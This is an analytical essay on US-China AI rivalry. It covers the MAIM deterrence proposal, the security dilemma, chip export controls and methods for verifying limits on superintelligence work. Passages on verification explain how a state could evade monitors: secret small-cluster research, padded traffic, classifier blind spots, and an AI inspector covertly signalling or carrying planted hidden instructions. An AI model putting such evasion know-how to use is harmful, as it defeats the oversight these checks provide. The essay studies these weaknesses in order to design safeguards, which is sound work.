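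Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, and their theory of deterrence depends on recognising when a state is trying to build it. A promise that America will "lead the World in Super Intelligence" is a declared bid for superintelligence under their definition, but under Trump's it means more of what American companies already do. Chinese officials presumably know the difference. But if Washington ever wanted to say that it was not pursuing superintelligence, it would now struggle to say so clearly.

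### Has Washington adopted competitiveness without restraint?

Clayton gave the administration's best explanation of its policy when he told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He argued that falling behind increases the dangers from America's adversaries, while being first would put the country in a better position to deal with them. He has also rejected a pause because he says other countries would continue. David Sacks, Trump's first AI adviser, supported slowing down but told the laboratories to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission", KUNR reports. He thinks a company that believes AI is moving too fast can slow down by itself.

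Hendrycks and colleagues agree with Clayton that a voluntary pause would fail because nobody can trust a rival to stop. Clayton concludes that America should arrive first, while they conclude that each side should be able to stop the other. Clayton's argument addresses the danger of coming second, but not the danger that China attacks because it expects to come second, or that America arrives first and loses control. Beijing could also make the same argument, and the two countries cannot both be first.

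Washington has adopted elements of all three parts of the proposal: competitiveness, nonproliferation and deterrence. On competitiveness, it has taken up the measures on chips and military AI but largely ignored those on AI agents and foreign scientists. It has adopted much of the nonproliferation part through export controls and DNA screening. It has also adopted the intelligence gathering proposed for deterrence. But neither the Action Plan nor the accord offers any of the restraints meant to make a rival feel safe: a declared limit on US ambitions, acceptance that US projects should remain vulnerable, or inspections of US data centres.

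Arguably, MAIM does not need Washington's endorsement. A government could talk of victory in public and still be cautious when an intelligence recursion was near, and governments rarely advertise plans for sabotage. But the proposal requires each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. A government that speaks only of winning also gives its own companies little warning that a rival might attack them.

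### Did earlier American proposals include restraint?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt chaired, was at least as competitive in its final report of March 2021. It wanted America to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips, to make its armed forces "AI-ready" by 2025, and to double federal spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion. It also wanted green cards for foreigners who earned doctorates in science and technology at American universities.

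But the commission also proposed ways to deal with rivals. The United States would declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons and ask Russia and China to do the same. It would also talk to both countries about how AI might affect a crisis. The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because it did not think anyone could verify compliance.

Joe Biden's national security memorandum on AI, issued in October 2024, followed a similar pattern. It told agencies to protect the AI industry from spies and make it easier for foreign AI experts to come to America. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from decisions on nuclear weapons. The Manhattan Project that the congressional commission proposed a month later broke with this approach by making it the goal to acquire AGI first.

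The Action Plan falls between the two. It has no crash programme for AGI. It keeps two of the 2021 commission's main ideas, domestic chip production and military adoption of AI, but leaves out the green cards and the talks with rivals.

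## How might China read the American build-up?

A country that makes more chips and drones to protect itself also becomes better able to threaten other countries, which cannot be sure that it will not do so. This problem is known as the security dilemma. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) contrasts it with life inside a country, where people can put bars on their windows without alarming anyone but criminals. States have fewer ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could raid any other country's coast and cut that country off from its colonies, whatever the British intended.

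If one state arms and others respond by arming, the first may decide that they were hostile all along and arm further. Political scientists call this a spiral. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) regards the result as tragic because both sides might have settled for being left alone.

### What makes the dilemma worse?

Jervis's first variable is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy another army and take its land than to protect one's own. When defence has the advantage, a state can restore its security by adding less strength than its rival did. Suppose America adds 100 units of strength, and each side then responds to the other's latest addition with one 60 percent as large. China adds 60, America 36, China about 22, and the additions keep shrinking towards zero, for a total of about 156 by America and 94 by China. If each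 response has to be larger than the addition before it, the build-up never levels off.

The second variable is whether states can tell offensive steps from defensive ones. If they can, a state that only wants to be safe can buy fortifications, and one that buys offensive weapons instead reveals that it wants more than safety.

The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and states cannot tell offensive steps from defensive ones. Europe before 1914 came close to this, because its generals wrongly believed that attack was easier. When defence has the advantage but the two kinds of step still look alike, states can judge each other partly by how much they spend. Spending is an imperfect guide, since a frightened state may spend as much as an aggressive one.

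A state's reaction also depends on how much it would lose if it held back and its rival did not. Jervis quotes the supporters of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb: "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." Their opponents thought America could safely fall behind for a while. Under MAIM's assumptions, reaching superintelligence second is the kind of loss the programme's supporters feared, so a government has a reason to react to early and ambiguous signs that a rival is trying to build it.

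Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual distinctions between offence and defence. Jervis counts the defence of cities as mainly offensive, because a state that no longer feared retaliation could do as it liked. Hendrycks and colleagues object to fortified data centres for much the same reason. By that logic, the ability to sabotage a rival's AI project is defensive, even though it involves breaking into the rival's computers.

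### How would the measures look from Beijing?

The table applies the two variables to five of the measures. This stretches the first variable a little, since Jervis used it to describe a whole military situation rather than a single purchase.

| Measure | Does it help attack or defence? | Can a rival tell which? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic AI chip fabs | Both | No | They protect supply during a blockade, but a chip looks the same whatever its owner trains on it. |
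| Drones | Defence at short range, attack at long range | Mostly | A drone on Taiwan with a range of 15 kilometres can hit a landing force but not the mainland. |
| AI command systems | Both | Hardly | The same software can guide interceptors or find missile launchers, and an update can change its use overnight. |
| Cyber offence | Attack, though MAIM relies on it for deterrence | No | The skills needed to stop a training run could also be used against a power grid. |
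| Law for AI agents | Neither | Yes | Governments publish their laws, and liability rules threaten nobody, though faster adoption may pay for more chips. |

Domestic chip factories pose no physical threat, so China's view of them depends largely on what it thinks they are for. Hendrycks and colleagues present them mainly as insurance against losing Taiwan. But they also warn that an invasion could end the West's "decisive AI chip advantage", and they want the Western world to remain "at the forefront". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the factories are meant to keep China behind for good. Insurance requires only enough chips to keep an economy and its armed forces running, but to keep a permanent lead the West would have to make more whenever China did.

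In his later essay, Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which two states that want only safety cannot both have it. If each feels safe only with the larger army, assurances of good intentions will not help. America and China would be in this position if America felt safe only with a decisive lead in chips and China felt safe only without a large disadvantage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM, predicts that any superpower would reject such a disadvantage, so its own theory gives China a reason to object to the American advantage the paper seeks to protect.

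### Would restraint look like weakness?

The rival account is that weakness encourages aggression and strength prevents it. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) explains that which account applies depends on the opponent. If China is greedy, the standard advice is to deter it by strengthening America's military advantages, making American resolve clear and using economic policy to weaken China. But these steps may make China more dangerous if it is insecure.

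Britain and France tried to avoid an unnecessary conflict with Germany between the wars, but Germany wanted more than security. Jervis thinks Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950 only because he was convinced America would not resist. In 1946, the Soviet diplomat Maxim Litvinov had privately told an American correspondent that Western concessions would only lead to more demands.

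Governments rarely know which kind of opponent they face. According to Jervis, the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and historians often need a state's archives to tell which motive was behind it. Even then, the answer can depend on how far back they trace the motives. Khrushchev seems to have put missiles in Cuba partly to press America over West Berlin, an offensive aim. But he cared about Berlin largely because he wanted to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany, which were mostly defensive aims.

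China is hard to classify for the same reason. Its government describes taking Taiwan as recovering its own territory, while most Taiwanese would experience it as conquest. Beijing could be both greedy about Taiwan and insecure about AI. In that case, short-range drones on Taiwan would discourage an attack without adding much to China's fears, but openly pursuing permanent superiority in chips would add to them considerably.

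### Which Chinese plans came first?

A spiral requires China to react to American measures. But much of China's work on AI and chips would probably have happened anyway, because Beijing planned it before those measures. The table lists some of the main Chinese steps alongside American ones.

| Chinese step | Date | American step shortly before | Was it a reaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First national chip fund, 138.7 billion yuan | 2014 | No broad chip controls | No |
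| Plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | July 2017 | No broad chip controls | No |
| Third national chip fund, 344 billion yuan | May 2024 | Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Partly |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America | December 2024 | New chip controls the day before | Yes |
| AI Plus targets | August 2025 | AI Action Plan a month earlier | Mostly not |
| Wider controls on rare earths | October 2025 | Trade blacklist extended to subsidiaries ten days earlier | Yes |
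| Threat of countermeasures | November 2026 | Limits on remote computing the day before | Yes |

China has long aimed for self-sufficiency. In 2015 the State Council, China's cabinet, published Made in China 2025, which set a goal of producing 70 percent of core components and basic materials at home by 2025. Chip production fell well short. Washington's restrictions on Huawei, followed by its broad chip controls, gave Beijing a stronger reason to spend, and China's third chip fund was about two and a half times the size of the first. But a growing industry might have attracted more money anyway, so the whole increase can't be attributed to the controls.

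In October 2025 the Communist Party's leadership called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies under the next five-year plan. The phrase suggests more urgency than the earlier plans did, and the most obvious explanation is the years of American controls in between.

AI Plus is the Chinese government's programme to put AI to work across the economy. It covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. Its name appeared in the premier's work report in March 2024, more than a year before the American AI Action Plan. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for new kinds of intelligent device and AI agent to be in use across more than 70 percent of the relevant market by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. These targets concern how widely people use AI, not how capable the best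 model is, and in this respect AI Plus resembles the parts of the American plan that deal with slow adoption.

### How has Beijing answered export controls?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 Trump changed course and said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The conditions favored American customers. Sales to China could not exceed half of what American customers bought or reduce the supply available to them, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

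If American restrictions alone were driving China's pursuit of self-sufficiency, the offer should have weakened it. Chinese chip companies were still working hard to break what Ruwitch (2025), in *In the shadow of U.S. export controls*, calls a Western "choke hold". Beijing itself then held back many of the chips that Washington was willing to sell:

- In July 2026 it was preparing to allow limited purchases of the H200. Analysts whom Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, cites thought it wanted to ease a shortage of chips for training while keeping self-sufficiency as the goal.
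- The first deliveries arrived by August under import licences that China granted case by case. The American licences let each buyer have up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.
- By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 H200s waited in Hong Kong for permission to enter.

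An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong were equal to about a quarter of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. A government reacting only to a shortage would presumably have let them in. But insecurity can also explain the refusal to do so. A country that has lost its supplier once may not want its industry to depend on that supplier again, even if the controls are relaxed. EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026) summarises a Heritage Foundation commentary, which argues that Beijing is torn between wanting Nvidia out in the long run and needing its chips now.

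On 17 November Nvidia confirmed that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, but did not explain why. It had sold $2.4 billion worth of them to Chinese customers in the previous quarter. Anyone in Beijing who had argued against relying on Nvidia could now claim to have been right.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

A day before Nvidia's announcement, Washington closed another source of computing power. Chinese companies had been renting chips in foreign data centres because the earlier controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. BIS (2026), the American agency that administers export controls, announced a new rule to close this gap. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives a Chinese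 company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At 40 percent utilisation, 750 H100s would need about 53 years for a training run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The rule therefore covers sites far too small to support a superintelligence bid on their own. A low limit is sensible because a company could otherwise rent modest amounts of computing power from many separate data centres. But Beijing can fairly say that controls with such a low limit also affect ordinary Chinese businesses.

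The rule also requires licences for some advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which Washington suspects are smuggling routes. *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, accused America of unjustifiably holding back China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both ministries had reason to sound stern because Xi was about to host Trump for their third summit of the year. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* notes that a trade truce between the two countries was also due to expire in January.

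Neither ministry said what the countermeasures would be. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures'* suggests they may involve rare earths, because a truce covering China's controls on them ends on 10 January 2027. China dominates the refining of these metals, which manufacturers need for drone motors and other products. Retaliation over chips could therefore slow drone manufacturing, another of the competitiveness measures.

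The rule will probably hurt China in the short run. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* cites an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30 percent of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expected Chinese companies' overseas computing power to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the restrictions would set "everyone back in China". Domestic production cannot quickly replace this supply. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, is running at 98 percent of capacity, and some buyers wait more than a year for its latest chips.

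A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI nonetheless told The Straits Times that he saw the curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves". Other Chinese analysts expect a long halt in Nvidia's shipments to speed up the move to domestic chips, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. The Communist Party owns that newspaper, which therefore has reason to be optimistic, but American companies that want to sell to China make a similar argument. The controls may keep China behind for several years while giving it more reason to build an industry that America cannot restrict.

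Washington may also tighten its export controls again. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said on 29 November that it would if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. Trump has said that America wants to sell China only less advanced chips, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. That is hard for Beijing to distinguish from a policy of permanent superiority.

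China has reacted most sharply to what America withholds, which falls mostly under export controls rather than competitiveness. There is much less evidence that it fears what America builds. When China's commerce ministry opened an investigation into American chip subsidies in January 2025, it complained of unfair competition in older kinds of chip, not of danger to China's security. China sanctioned the drone maker Skydio after sales to Taiwan, so it was apparently worried more about where the drones were going than about how many America had. A chip factory in Arizona may alarm China mainly because export controls stop China from buying the factory's chips.

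### What does China's military want from AI?

China's armed forces also had plans for AI before MAIM. The government's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese officers use "intelligentisation" for the stage of military modernisation that follows computers and networks. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 343 Chinese military AI contracts from 2020 and estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included systems for analysing intelligence, maintaining equipment and guiding unmanned vehicles. In September 2025 China displayed several new kinds of drone at a military parade in Beijing.

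Military AI offers better evidence of a spiral than the chip funds do. In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), Elsa Kania, a specialist in Chinese military writing, found that Chinese strategists had closely followed the "Third Offset", an Obama-era programme meant to preserve American military superiority, partly through AI and robotics. The strategists worried that it would leave China a generation behind. The programme thus helped persuade China's military to invest in the same technology.

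In a paper submitted to the United Nations in December 2021, China asked countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI. The request served China's interests as the weaker side, and China has kept buying military AI since. Still, it shows which American aim China says it opposes. That aim is close to what Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call a strategic monopoly.

### Is China racing for superintelligence?

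Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a race to AGI has begun. They think a state might be justified in racing if its rival were certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible and warn that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

A small change to their prisoner's dilemma shows why beliefs about China matter. Suppose that a hurried project is so dangerous that mutual restraint is worth 4 points and racing alone only 3, instead of the other way round. The other payoffs stay at 2 each if both race and 0 for a state that holds back alone. Jervis calls a game of this kind a stag hunt. If p is the probability that the rival races, the average results are:

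- Racing: 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p
- Holding back: 4(1 − p) + 0p = 4 − 4p

Racing is the better choice once p, the probability that the rival has already begun racing, exceeds one third. A government that thinks this probability is 40 percent could therefore start a race that nobody wants. If coming second were worth 1 point instead of 0, p would have to exceed one half for racing to be the better choice.

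There is some evidence that China is racing. In a 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's goal was AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said AGI was only the beginning and the final goal was a self-improving superintelligence. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET argue that Beijing supports several routes to AGI, including robots that learn from their surroundings and systems modelled on the brain. If they are right, a rival that looks only for huge training runs could miss part of the effort.

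In April 2023 the Politburo, the Chinese Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Some translators render this as "artificial general intelligence", which sounds like the declared goal of an American laboratory. Others render it as "general-purpose AI", which could describe any chatbot that handles many kinds of task. The statement also told officials to guard against risks, so it is weak evidence of a race under either translation.

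The argument that China is not racing to superintelligence rests mainly on how its government uses its money and power. The government judges its AI Plus initiative by how widely AI is adopted. It has also held up hundreds of thousands of useful chips in Hong Kong, which makes little sense if China's leaders believe that superintelligence is a few years away and that whoever gets it first will dominate everyone else. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Global Times that the gap between the best American and Chinese models could last for some time, but that China could match or beat America at making practical AI cheap and widely available.

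Beijing's refusal of chips is better evidence about when its leaders expect superintelligence than about whether they want it. A government that thought superintelligence was 20 years away might well give up imported chips now to build a stronger industry later. The refusal is also weak evidence about private companies. As far as anyone outside Alibaba knows, Wu still had his ambition in November 2026, when he said the company might scale back its long-term data centre plans because of the American rule.

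The Chinese government does not appear to be running an urgent project to build superintelligence, although some of the companies it supports would like to build it. China could be hiding such a project, but turning away so many chips would then be odd, because the project could have used them under a commercial label.

China's intelligence services presumably ask the same questions about America. They have stronger public evidence of a race than America has about China, including the American laboratories' declared goals and the White House's talk of winning.

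## What limits could keep competition from becoming a superintelligence race?

A government that wants to convince a rival that its chip fabs and military AI are not part of a superintelligence bid has to offer evidence the rival can check. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest several ways to do this, and other researchers have since worked on the details. None would require a state to stop producing chips or buying drones. The table gives a rough judgement of how ready each is.

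| Limit | Readiness in late 2026 | Measure it would make less alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Declared data centres and inspections | Usable now, but not continuously | Chip manufacturing |
| Records of chip location | The parts exist, but no agreement uses them | Chip manufacturing |
| Chip modes that block large training runs | Designs exist, untested against a determined government | Chip manufacturing |
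| Thresholds on automated AI research | No agreed definition | Commercial AI agents, recruitment of AI scientists |
| AI inspectors | Speculative | Military AI at secret sites |
| Joint off-switches | An idea without an agreed design | Cyber offence |
| Crisis hotline | Agreed in September 2026, details unpublished | AI command systems, cyber offence |

### Counting and locating chips

Each state would first give the other a list of its large data centres and the number of chips in each. Inspectors would visit the sites, tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits, and satellites would look for unlisted sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but labour-intensive and impossible to do continuously. A state could therefore switch a site to permitted work before inspectors arrived, and the chips would hold no trace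 of what they had computed earlier.

The list is only reliable if the chips are counted accurately. Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers to obtain a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer, and want officials to check that obsolete chips are out of use. Their aim is to stop smuggling, but the same records could reassure a superpower if they began at the fab, with inspectors counting the chips made in Arizona. The count would have to be very accurate, because an error of one percent in America's roughly 12 million H100-equivalents could miss 120,000, more than enough to run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher at 10 chips each.

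Chips can also help to prove where they are. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server at a known location within a millisecond must be less than 100 kilometres away. The chip can delay its answer to seem further off, but it cannot answer faster than the signal travels. To make it seem closer, a cheat would have to copy its secret key onto a device in the right place. It would be simpler for the owner to leave the chip where it is and let someone abroad use it over the internet, since location records show which country a chip is in but not who is using it or for what.

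*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold as an alternative to tracking everything. The threshold is an amount of compute above which a state could break the agreement, so inspectors would have to verify only what exceeds it. The agreement would also have to specify which types of chip count. The paper leaves out consumer graphics chips, and it is still unknown whether a state could use enough of them to cheat.

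### Blocking large training runs

Firmware, the code closest to the hardware, could restrict which other chips a chip can connect to, or limit it to running finished models unless somebody authorises training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also limit the speed of connections between chips.

A firmware limit on the connections between groups of chips works because chips that train a model together have to keep combining their results. Suppose each group of a few hundred chips holds a copy of a model and has to send 2 trillion bytes after every training step. At 50 billion bytes a second, this takes 40 seconds, so communication would take about 46 days over a run of 100,000 steps. If the firmware limited each group's outside connection to 125 million bytes a second, communication would take about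 50 years. Customers would hardly notice the limit, because each group can answer them separately and text takes up little capacity.

The obvious way to cheat is to combine results less often. If the groups did so once every 500 steps, the 50 years would shrink to 37 days. Such methods already exist, though they can make training less efficient. A state could also make chips without the restriction, which is easier for a country with its own fabs. Chip modes would therefore need inspections at the fab as well as at the data centre. If inspectors could not get enough assurance, the draft treaty would have the owner switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm they stayed off.

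### Limiting automated research

Chip modes would do little to stop an intelligence recursion, because copies of an AI researcher can run in the same mode as a chatbot. The limit has to apply to the research itself. Hendrycks and Khoja would set the limit at fully autonomous research, but a laboratory could automate nearly everything and keep a few people to approve the results. Governments could set a tighter limit, such as a maximum number of AI copies working on AI research, or human approval for every experiment above a certain size. A laboratory would then have to disclose how much of its research is done by AI, and could cheat by labeling some of that research as product development.

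A limit on what models can do would be harder to apply. MIRI points out that a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research, that developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, and that better tools can add to those abilities after training.

### Is this data centre serving customers or doing research?

Suppose an inspector visits a data centre with 100,000 chips. The owner says the chips run AI agents for businesses. The inspector wants to know whether they are running 10,000 AI researchers instead.

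| Signal | Serving customers | Automated research | Does it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, buildings and power supply | The same | The same | No |
| Type of computation | Mostly running finished models | Mostly the same, plus experiments | Hardly |
| Daily pattern | Busier in working hours | Steady | A little, unless the owner fills quiet hours with other jobs |
| Data leaving the site | Answers to many customers | Little, since results stay inside | Often |
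| Content of the work | Varied | Training code and test results | Usually, but the inspector has to read it |
| New models | Arrive after training elsewhere | May come from the site's own experiments | Yes, if inspectors track every model |

If each chip produces 4,000 bytes of text a second, the site produces 400 million bytes a second. A chatbot service sends most of that to its customers, while a research programme might send out 1 percent of it in reports. But business agents can produce long chains of reasoning that customers never see. If customers receive a tenth of the text, the gap narrows from a hundredfold to tenfold, and the research programme's owner could close it by sending meaningless data to an accomplice. Low traffic is a good reason to look more closely but does not prove anything.

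*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to check what a cluster's owner says it was used for. A device on the cables records timestamped hashes of all data entering or leaving the cluster. Hashes are short codes that change if the data changes but do not reveal it. The owner later has to show that the declared work matches the hashes. If 1 percent of the traffic came from undeclared work and the inspector checked 300 random samples, the chance of missing all of it would be 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. However, the method confirms only that the owner described the work truthfully, so somebody still has to decide whether that work was allowed.

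*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests detecting AI research with classifiers, programs that would sort everything users ask a model and everything it produces. Suppose a site handles 100 million requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one in a thousand, giving 100,000 false alarms. If 10,000 AI researchers each make 100 requests a day and the classifier catches 90 percent, they would add 900,000 alarms, which would be easy to notice. A hundred researchers would add only 9,000, which could pass for an ordinary fluctuation. Customers who do AI research themselves would also set off the classifier.

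New models are the best evidence of a recursion, because it eventually has to produce one. The same paper proposes that inspectors review the code of permitted training runs for new methods and check the training data. It also identifies the main way to evade these checks, which is to do the research on a small secret cluster and then use the results in a large run at a monitored site. Inspectors would then have to recognise an idea they had never seen before, possibly one that an AI had invented. With this much access, they could probably rule out a huge training run and detect a large group of AIs doing research, but they might well miss a small group.

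### Can a state open its data centres safely?

Reading prompts and training code would reveal much more than whether a state is complying. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main reason rivals keep paying for arms races they could avoid by negotiating. Monitoring has to reveal enough to prove compliance, but not so much that it threatens the monitored state's security. If one side needs more access than the other can safely give, no agreement is possible, even if both would benefit from it.

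An inspector at a frontier data centre could learn how to copy the model and how to disable the centre. MAIM makes the risk of sabotage somewhat easier to accept, because both states are supposed to leave their projects open to it anyway. But in a war over Taiwan, China could use the same knowledge to shut down models that American forces relied on. The risk of copying falls mainly on whichever country is ahead. If both countries opened their best laboratories, America would probably give away more than it learned.

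War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI and warns against expecting Cold War-style bargains to work there. Some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. Rivals in an AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may have no similar reason for restraint.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI inspectors could ease the problem. An AI would read the code and commands at the site and report only whether the owner was complying. The owner could then erase the AI, whereas a human inspector would remember what they saw. An AI that reported a single yes or no each day would send out 365 bits a year. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), at 16 bits each, takes up 16 trillion bits, so nobody could steal the model this way. But 365 bits is about 45 characters, enough for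 a password, so the owner would need to be sure that the inspector was not choosing its verdicts to send a message.

Each government would also have to trust the inspecting model. The visiting side might have planted hidden instructions in it, and the host might show it false records or find inputs that fool it. Hashes of the site's traffic would make false records harder to use. If the model answered only "no," leaders would have to consider sabotage without knowing what it had found. Asking for its reasons would again put the host's secrets at risk.

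*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) evaluates a technology by how it affects states' ability to monitor from outside, demonstrably control the information they reveal, and hide things. An AI inspector would help most with control over information. But AI can also improve spying and perhaps concealment, so its overall effect on arms control is uncertain. For now, AI inspectors seem more useful for preventing theft than for reducing mistrust. The draft treaty makes a sensible compromise by giving foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive sites and relying more on automated checks there.

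### Who would control the off-switch?

Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches as a cooperative form of sabotage but do not explain how they would work. They also suggest that chips should need regular authorisation to keep running, so one possible switch would stop every chip at a large site after 30 days unless it received a new code signed by both governments. A worried government could then stop the work at the site without a cyberattack, although the switch would reveal nothing about that work.

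A state making a superintelligence bid would refuse to stop its chips if the shutdown switch required both governments' consent. If either government could use the switch alone, it could also do so in a trade dispute and cut off hospitals and banks using the same site, so the switch would be safer at sites reserved for frontier training. Cheats could remove the chips' locks, steal the signing keys or keep unlocked chips elsewhere. Few governments would give a rival this power before years of successful inspections.

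### What have America and China agreed so far?

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue on AI, which the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, linked mainly to keeping advanced models away from non-state groups (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). At their September summit in Washington they agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a further round of talks by November, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China confirmed both (Mint, *US-China AI hotline*). But the White House gave no date for opening the channel, and neither side had defined an incident or said what information it would share (InfoCom 2026, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*).

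Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested which incidents the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Both governments would first need to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson says anything affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

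A government chooses what to say over a hotline, so it could use one to pass off an attack as an accident. It also can't explain an accident until the company at fault comes forward. After July's break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted responsibility five days after Hugging Face announced the breach. A hotline would be most useful for real accidents, when both sides want to avoid a fight.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and set up the incident channel (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). None of these aims covers chip counts, inspections or automated research. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but the two sides announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best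 option to contain chip row*). The leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The day after the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond Xi's 2024 understanding with Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes it. Xi said more generally that AI should always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Neither country could easily check whether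 the other was keeping such a promise, because a software update can remove the human from a decision.

### Would the industry accept a slower pace?

Some AI company leaders have also supported limits. On 12 September, two months after a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. ANI reported that his essay called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Such evaluators could notice a recursion early, but Beijing would have little reason to rely on people admitted by American companies. Global cooperation is therefore the step most relevant to MAIM, and no company can achieve it alone.

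Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had on its own delayed a model over safety concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Trump objects to international limits, and in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the results of the September summit may already be close to the most America and China can manage, VOA reported. He thinks competition complicates the talks because America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

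Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, acknowledge the argument that slowing down would also delay safety research, because researchers learn to control advanced AI partly by studying more capable systems. That may reduce the benefit of slower development, but it does not help a government that reaches a recursion before its researchers know how to control one.

### Is this a treaty under another name?

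Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM as stable without long treaty negotiations. Sceptics can fairly reply that inspections, chip records and off-switches would in effect require a treaty, because they would need agreed definitions, rights of access and a way to settle disputes. Hendrycks and Khoja partly accept this, saying that minimal forms of MAIM need no treaty but more stable ones include verification and enforcement.

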